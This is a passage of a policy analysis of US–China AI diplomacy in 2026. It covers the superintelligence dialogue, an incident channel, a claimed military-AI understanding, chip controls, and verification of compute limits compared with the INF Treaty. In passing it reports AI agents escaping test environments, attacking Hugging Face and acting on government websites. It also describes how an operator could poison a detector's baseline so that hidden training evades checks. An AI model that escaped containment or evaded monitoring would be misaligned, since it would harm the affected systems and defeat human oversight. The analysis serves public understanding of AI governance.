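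This was a change from 2024, when technology officials and diplomats had handled the subject. Bessent and He had better access to their leaders than the 2024 Geneva teams did, but they were also responsible for tariffs, so either government could easily make progress on AI depend on a trade concession.

Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. He told CNBC, according to the Hong Kong outlet now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, that he hoped to start work on protocols that would give both sides a shared understanding of the main risks. He named non-state groups, including those operating online, and AI agents that escape control. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

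Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published the visit's results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account comes from *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. The American column below follows Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

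| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |
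| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The accounts differ only on the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and Xi does not seem to have adopted it. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, only Trump used it, while Xi spoke of artificial intelligence. The difference matters little by itself, but it shows that a White House report of what both leaders agreed may not describe what the Chinese government then does.

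Meanwhile, Trump told other audiences that he did not want AI rules. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in". After meeting Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, includes these remarks. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

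The administration was less hands-off in practice than these speeches suggest. Earlier that summer it had restricted the release of a model from the American company Anthropic, although it soon lifted the restrictions. It is also unclear whether Trump described China's position correctly. Beijing called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's risks.

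Prescott thought the two leaders had chosen "ceremony over action" and warned that people might remember the summit as a fatal blunder. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were more favorable, seeing no major breakthrough but valuing the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments had also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Prescott was right that the leaders had not restricted anything. But unlike the Geneva talks of 2024, this dialogue had a date for its next meeting, which both governments had published.

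### The incident channel

An incident channel could be useful even between governments that accept no limits on AI. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into servers in China, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for a government attack. American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly that it was an accident and help them stop the agent.

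Something close to the first half of this had already happened inside the United States in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When CNBC asked about the attack, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents and said AI companies could slow down at any time.

For a warning to arrive in time, officials would have to settle in advance which incidents to report, how quickly, and what the other side should do with the information. The companies would also have to tell their own governments first. The INF Treaty dealt with a simpler version of this problem by giving each side 48 hours to report that it had finished moving a missile.

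None of this appears in the September announcements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but this lets the government deciding whether to call set the threshold. In November, Bessent spoke of each side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Even then, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

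In the week of Xi's visit, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Neither government said in its account whether such a case would meet the threshold for Washington to report it to Beijing.

It is also unclear how much of a channel exists. Prescott cites a Politico report that it might amount to Bessent and He calling each other, and a Wired report that Trump had not approved a more formal system and China had not explicitly signed on. Xinhua's announcement on 26 September partly resolved the doubt about China by confirming that Beijing had agreed to establish a channel. Neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel is working.

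### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A shared testing method would have been a modest but concrete result.

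Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control. Trump said that they should cooperate more in areas including farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua presented these as each man's own remarks. The only agreement it reported was to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

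Trump was still wary of rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day Bessent described a much more specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

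No known Chinese text confirms this. Neither Xinhua's Chinese account nor its English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions military decisions. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on the same day deals with other subjects. No known American text confirms the claim either, so Bessent's interview is its only known source.

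Bessent was in Shenzhen and had led the AI talks, so he was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in making the result sound firm. The leaders may have reached an oral understanding that Xinhua left out, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more precise. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the commitment in almost the same words.

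It is also hard to say what the understanding would require. In the same interview Bessent gave two narrower versions. In one, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These differ a good deal in practice:

- **Any military decision.** Read literally, this would cover automatic defences that use AI. Navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person may be too slow.
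- **Autonomy in major actions.** This would allow automatic defences, but somebody would have to decide which actions are major.
- **Launching a major operation.** A commander could order a large drone attack and leave the software to choose every target. A human would have been involved in the launch.

The last version would require very little of either country. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. China has said it supports a ban on some of these weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

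If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima commitment. But the two governments have not written it down. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### The missing November round

There is no public report that the dialogue round due in November took place. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, about what the two sides should discuss next. A caption still described the round as set for November. Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had said he wanted to discuss in Shenzhen. By 5 December neither side was known to have named participants or announced results.

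The officials may still have talked. Bessent was in Shenzhen, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng among those at the leaders' meeting, so the two men who had started the dialogue in September were in the same city. But both governments had announced the round in advance and would have had good reason to announce that it had happened. If they only missed the date, that need not be serious. Gorbachev visited the United States about a year later than Reagan had expected, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty during that visit.

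### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run their models. Ordinary export controls stop companies from shipping the chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. The new measures also covered chips in those data centres.

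After the summit, Bessent said the administration had "curtailed" such remote access. Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as the company's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

Unlike the leaders' statements, these controls apply to particular chips and have legal force, and an American agency enforces them. China has no part in writing them and gets nothing in return. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials had already protested against American restrictions. China broke off nuclear talks that July over arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the chip controls. Whether the controls delayed the AI dialogue is unclear.

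Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using online. These views are consistent, but one department was asking Chinese officials to share their methods of testing AI while another was trying to slow down the companies that would do the testing. Bessent had voiced disagreements with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but played them down after the summit.

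Washington was restricting Chinese software too. Around the beginning of November, the government told federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article from the state-run People's Daily Online. The article also noted that Microsoft had been offering one of DeepSeek's models to its customers.

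### Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their main unfinished business is trade, where they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and decide what happens to their tariff truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the unfinished tariff deal and the new chip controls as tests of the improved relationship.

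The G20 is unlikely to produce AI rules, since the United States has asked members not to govern the technology. Trump and Xi could still use their own meeting to publish the military understanding or set a new date for the dialogue. As of 5 December, neither government was known to have promised either step.

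## Which conditions behind the INF Treaty are missing from US–China AI diplomacy

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders (2026) wrote that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated an arms agreement to prevent nuclear war and that "Trump and Xi must do the same". Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) had reported the appeal by 14 September. Seventeen Democratic senators also asked Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*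 says they wanted a formal agreement. Prescott asked for less, arguing that some kind of understanding could reduce the risk even if the two countries only acted in parallel.

Comparisons like Sanders's are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. But Reagan and Gorbachev had several advantages that Trump and Xi may not have. Most of the conditions below come from the competing explanations of the INF Treaty. The condition about ownership is new, because who owned the missiles was not an issue in 1987.

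| Condition | INF Treaty, 1985–87 | Five-power statement, 2022 | US–China AI, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined object to limit | Present: ground-launched missiles, by range | Absent | Absent, though researchers have proposed some |
| A negotiating forum with a mandate | Present: the Geneva talks | Partial: regular meetings, but not about cuts | Partial: a dialogue for exchanging views |
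| A side that thinks it cannot win the race | Disputed: Gorbachev thought the race unaffordable | Absent | Absent |
| A leader able to overrule his military and industry | Present: Gorbachev did so several times | Partial: it varied, and none of the five is known to have tried | Partial: Trump has used his power briefly; Xi's is untested |
| State ownership of the thing limited | Present | Present | Absent: private companies own the leading American models |
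| A dispute that can be set aside | Present from February 1987: SDI | Absent: Ukraine and Taiwan | Disputed: chip controls |
| A workable means of checking | Present by December 1987 | Partial: satellites, with New START inspections on hold | Partial: large data centres, but not reliably what they do |

### Something to limit

The INF negotiators knew what they were banning. They argued for months about the Oka, whose range Soviet officials put just below the 500 km limit, but everyone agreed that it was a missile and that its range determined whether the ban applied. In their official accounts of the AI talks, neither the US nor China has named a kind of system that either country would limit.

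Some critics think AI offers nothing suitable for a treaty to name. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call AI arms control a "category error". They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also considers the nuclear analogy flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

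This objection is strong against a treaty about how people use AI but weaker against one about how companies build it, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Several proposals therefore limit the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, with an article on checking how operators use their chips.

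The proposals differ widely, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another proposal would ban them above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest limit. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ as a threshold, but developers of models above it only take on extra duties.

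A limit on computing would also become outdated, unlike a limit on missile range, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A limit that covered every dangerous model one year might miss some the next. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would require a new negotiation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also points out that even if inspectors could prove a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody would still have to show that this made it safe.

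The two governments could limit something other than quantity. They might agree, to use one of Baker and colleagues' examples, that no developer should release an advanced model widely before testing whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods in Shenzhen pointed in this direction. Such a rule would resemble the Stockholm accord more than the INF Treaty, because it would regulate an activity without abolishing anything.

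### A forum with a mandate

When Reagan and Gorbachev called for early progress on INF in 1985, their delegations in Geneva already had instructions to negotiate on it. The delegates to the US–China AI dialogue are instructed to exchange views. In this respect the dialogue is closer to the regular meetings of the five nuclear powers, which produced a glossary. There is also no public sign that the dialogue's November round took place.

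Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues against judging the dialogue and the incident channel as arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no verification or enforcement. She prefers to call them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them avoid escalating by accident.

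Cold War history gives her some support. The nuclear risk reduction centres grew out of the Geneva statement and later carried the INF Treaty's data exchanges. An incident channel could similarly gain a second use. The Stockholm accord, also a confidence-building measure, got Soviet officials used to the idea of foreign inspectors.

The Stockholm accord included inspections, but the September announcements do not require either side to show the other anything. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts, which would be a modest way to begin. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, advise doing the technical work now even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 also worked without a government agreement to verify.

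### Does one side have to lose first?

The most serious historical argument against an early deal comes from Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on Russian arms control at the State Department. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he divides past strategic weapons agreements into two groups. In most of them, such as SALT II and START, the two countries were already roughly equal and stayed that way. In the others, one country accepted a disadvantage because it had concluded it could not win. He finds no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on a strategically critical technology while it still thought it could catch up.

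McGuire estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and says China still believes it can overtake them. He therefore considers an agreement on AI development extremely unlikely for now. He does not oppose one in principle, but he thinks the United States must first convince China that it will not catch up.

His main example of a state that had given up is the Soviet Union when it signed the INF Treaty. By his account, Gorbachev decided that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, particularly as American missile defence and precision weapons improved, and so accepted a treaty that required it to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Some of the record supports this. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo about an arms race "beyond our strength", and Chernyaev wrote that the country could not revive without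 escaping it.

The rest fits less well. The Soviet Union was well ahead in the weapons that the treaty banned, and the United States had been catching up since 1983. The two countries' strategic arsenals were of similar size. McGuire can reply that he means the overall competition, in which the Soviet economy was clearly losing, but a test that broad makes it hard to say in advance which state is trailing and makes the rule harder to disprove.

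The Politburo also did not sound as if it was admitting defeat when it separated INF from the arms control package in February 1987. Ligachev even thought that giving up the SS-20s would not weaken the country's defences. Gorbachev seems to have decided that the disadvantages of his lead in these missiles outweighed its benefits, not that he had lost.

McGuire's own account of the ABM Treaty suggests another way a government can come to accept limits. In 1972 the United States had better missile-defence technology, but it expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm any defence with cheap missiles. It accepted limits because its lead would have gained it little. Something similar could happen with AI if both governments came to believe that the most advanced systems might escape whoever built them. Sanders's appeal depends on their reaching that belief.

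They have not reached it yet. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that joint action is very difficult because they believe in AI's competitive value.

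So the INF record supports a weaker rule than McGuire's, which is that at least one leader has to think staying in the race is not worth it. The difference matters for US policy because, if China must first accept that it has lost, the United States should widen its lead and wait. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual one. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed unequal numbers of missiles, but both ended with none of the kinds it covered. An agreement that froze an American lead in AI would not offer China an equal result.

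### Leaders and their own side

Gorbachev could impose a concession on people who hated it, as he did when he gave up the Oka missile. Xi presumably has comparable power over China's armed forces and companies, but he has not had to use it for an AI agreement with the United States, so outsiders can't be sure what resistance he would face.

Trump's short-lived restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model showed that he can act against an AI company but is reluctant to. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a similar retreat over an executive order that would have let developers submit advanced models to federal agencies for voluntary review. Trump was due to issue it on 21 May but postponed it after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to offer their models for government review 30 days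 before release.

Trump said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of leading China, so he largely agreed with the companies opposing the order, and they did not overrule him. Those companies also have money to spend to preserve that agreement. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

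American voters are less enthusiastic. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Ferguson cites another in which almost 80% of Trump's voters wanted more regulation. A president who changed his mind would have public support, as Reagan did in 1987.

For a treaty he would still need two-thirds of the Senate, and the September letter had only 17 signatures, all from Democrats.

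### Private companies

In 1987 the two governments owned every missile they promised to destroy, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models today. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq compares this to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories competed to make the bombs.

Private companies made the American missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Fear of Soviet inspectors in contractors' plants helped persuade Washington to drop inspections at suspect sites. Soviet inspectors still spent years at the gate of the Hercules plant in Utah, so private ownership does not make inspection impossible. But Hercules was making missile parts for the government, while an AI company sells to millions of customers. An inspector might also copy the company's trained model, which could be most of what the company is worth.

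To carry out an AI treaty, the US government would need authority over its own companies, and so far it has little authority specific to AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Ferguson notes that the existing federal AI standards centre has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior AI researcher can earn. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December under a voluntary accord with the White House.

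Outside evaluators have begun working inside the companies anyway. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays.

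These evaluators have a closer view than the Americans at Votkinsk, who could not go inside the factory. But the companies invited them, and they have no obligations to Beijing. A Chinese official deciding whether the United States was keeping an agreement would be relying on American nonprofits that American companies could ask to leave. The arrangements are more useful as practice, since they show what outsiders need to see and which secrets a company insists on keeping.

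*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Laiq wants a US–China deal first. Each has a point. A government cannot promise another country that its companies will obey rules it has no power to enforce. But passing those rules at home will be difficult as long as companies can say that they would hand the lead to China. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

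Prescott's idea of acting in parallel might get around this. Without a treaty, each government could adopt similar rules for its own companies and keep them as long as the other did. Dodge and Hochberg would object that American courts would enforce the American rules while the Communist Party ignored the Chinese ones. That risk is real, but it is smaller for a government that can repeal its own rules than for one that has signed a treaty.

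### Are chip controls another SDI?

American chip controls resemble SDI in some ways. Each was a unilateral US policy that the other side wanted stopped and that the United States refused to bargain over. Gorbachev eventually set the dispute over SDI aside, but it is unclear whether Xi could do the same with the chip controls.

China has already dealt with some AI subjects separately from US chip controls. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while earlier controls were in force, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened them. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, or to warn each other about escaped AI agents, does not depend on how many chips China can buy.

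A limit on AI training would be harder to separate from chip controls than the INF Treaty was from SDI. SDI had no direct effect on missiles in Europe, so Gorbachev could give up the missiles and respond to SDI separately. Chip controls affect how much computing power China has, which is also what a training limit would cover. If both countries promised to stay below the same number of operations, Chinese officials would want to know why they still could not buy enough chips to reach that limit.

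The Pershing II may be a better comparison, because it was an American advantage that the Soviet Union badly wanted removed and could remove only by agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible trade in which China would receive chips in return for accepting checks on their use. If the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

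There are strong objections to this trade. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that even the possibility of trading away the controls makes allies less willing to cooperate with them and encourages companies to stay in the Chinese market. Dodge and Hochberg want the controls to remain unilateral and become much stricter. The trade would also be harder to reverse than the one in 1987. Both sides destroyed their missiles together, but China would keep any chips it had bought if the agreement collapsed.

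NATO announced in 1979 that the number of missiles it deployed would depend on the talks, so Soviet leaders knew that the missiles were negotiable. Washington is not known to have made a similar offer about its chip export controls. It may have limited time to make one, because the controls will lose value as China learns to make its own chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the present US advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

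### Finding the data centres

Inspectors enforcing a training limit would face two tasks. They would have to find the computers, and then establish what the computers were doing.

The first task gets harder as the limit gets stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The table below combines their descriptions with an illustrative calculation of how long each number of chips would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second.

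| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
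| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites can usually find data centres that use 10 megawatts or more, because the cooling equipment looks out of place. A classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found all the examples it was given above that size and missed all four below it. On these figures, satellites would be a good check on a limit of 10²⁷ but a poor one on the strictest proposed limit, which a data centre too small to stand out could break in a month.

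A government could also hide a large site, for example by disguising its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The other approach is to track the chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and memory from three suppliers. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips as they left, much as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk. For chips already sold, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that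 about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further work.

The chips also don't have to be in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) that participants trained together over the internet. A government could use this method to spread a forbidden project over many small sites, though intelligence agencies could look for the traffic between them.

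### Seeing what the chips are doing

Even if both governments declared their data centres and let inspectors in, the inspectors would still have to determine how the chips were being used. The same chips can train a new model, which an AI treaty might forbid, or run an existing one for customers, which it would allow. The nearest equivalent under the INF Treaty was telling banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s at Votkinsk.

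*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal hidden training. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector to the current the chip drew when idle or running a model, and had it flag anything else. He then hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

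With this method, inspectors do not need to guess how a cheat would disguise training. Kimpson cites earlier detectors that learned from examples of disguised training. They were right 97 or 98% of the time in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell to as low as 43% for one unfamiliar disguise.

The detector's weak point is the first recording. The detector sets its alarm level so that about 5% of the recordings of permitted work would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make those recordings, the detector treats the training as the most unusual part of normal work and raises its alarm level. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 of permitted work, making the training just over 5% of the total. This reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero without adding any alarms on permitted work. Checking the detector against ordinary training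 did not expose the problem.

INF inspectors also took reference measurements from the other side's equipment, but the Soviets could not temporarily change the length of an SS-20. The operator of an AI chip might be able to alter what is being measured, so inspectors would have to control the machine while they recorded it. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a tiny model, and he did not test an operator who adjusted his methods in response to the detector. The experiment is good evidence that the signal exists, but it does not yet show that inspectors could rely on it across a data centre with 100,000 chips.

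*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the data moving in and out of AI computers so that both sides could check it later. The device is so far a schematic design.

A third idea is to build a meter into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. It cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. Reagan's zero option took six years to become a treaty, but the SS-20 changed little in that time, whereas AI will probably change much more while the meters are being developed and adopted.

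Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six kinds of check, three technical and three that rely on people. They expect that a determined government could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence. These need little preparation, and a large secret project would involve many people who might talk, but it is uncertain how well these checks would work in a country that punishes informants.

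Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think it will likely be feasible to verify many agreements, even very soon, given substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were also political.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors who could shut down most of a data centre and monitor the rest in person would not need clever sensors, so a government that wanted an agreement badly enough could get one by accepting intrusive, expensive inspections. Better technology would let it reveal less and keep more of its computers running. Revealing less matters because of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector with full access to an AI chip might be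 able to copy the model on it, while a sensor on the power cable would probably reveal much less.

Dodge and Hochberg go further and call meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary. The INF record contradicts that as a general rule, since American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles and found roughly what it had declared. But the record supports their suspicion about cheating, because Russia very probably broke the treaty after the inspections had ended. A limit on AI training would also lack one advantage of the INF Treaty, because inspectors would need to know what a chip was running to identify a violation, whereas any SS-20 found after the ban took full effect would have been enough.

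These methods would also do little to verify the commitments on military AI that US officials have reported. Counting chips or measuring electric current would not show whether a person had approved a missile strike, and a weapon's software may need only a few onboard chips.

### What 1985 lacked

Trump and Xi are in some respects better placed than Reagan and Gorbachev were, most importantly because AI could harm both countries without either attacking the other. Missiles could cause a war through a false alarm, but they did not launch themselves and look for targets, which is close to what some AI agents have done. Prescott describes OpenAI agents that interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. He also cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in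 which models had misbehaved. Baker and colleagues suggest that a near-disaster could change governments' attitudes quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Chernobyl had a similar but smaller effect on Gorbachev.

Some AI developers are also asking for restraint, which missile manufacturers did not do. Besides Amodei's slowdown, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back his company's AI development in September and said that competition did not justify recklessness. Kydd's model implies that giving up part of a lead is a more convincing signal than signing a statement. But the companies made these decisions themselves and could quickly reverse them, and Trump told reporters at about the same time that there was little need to slow down, so Chinese officials had no reason to treat the decisions as an American concession.

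The chip supply chain is another advantage. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could give inspectors a record of most new AI chips. In the 1980s, no outside company made a part that both American and Soviet missiles needed. China may not trust a record that comes from America's partners, and the record will become less complete as China makes more of its own chips.

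Finally, researchers are working out how to verify an AI agreement before anyone has negotiated one. Reagan proposed the zero option in 1981, but his negotiators did not present a full inspection plan until March 1987. If Trump and Xi wanted to limit AI, they could start from several draft verification plans, although none has been tested at full scale.

Ferguson compares today with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race with almost no rules, and calls for a rapid move to a new détente based on AI arms control. If his comparison is right, an incident channel and an exchange of views are roughly what one would expect at this stage. The two superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the INF Treaty 24 years later.
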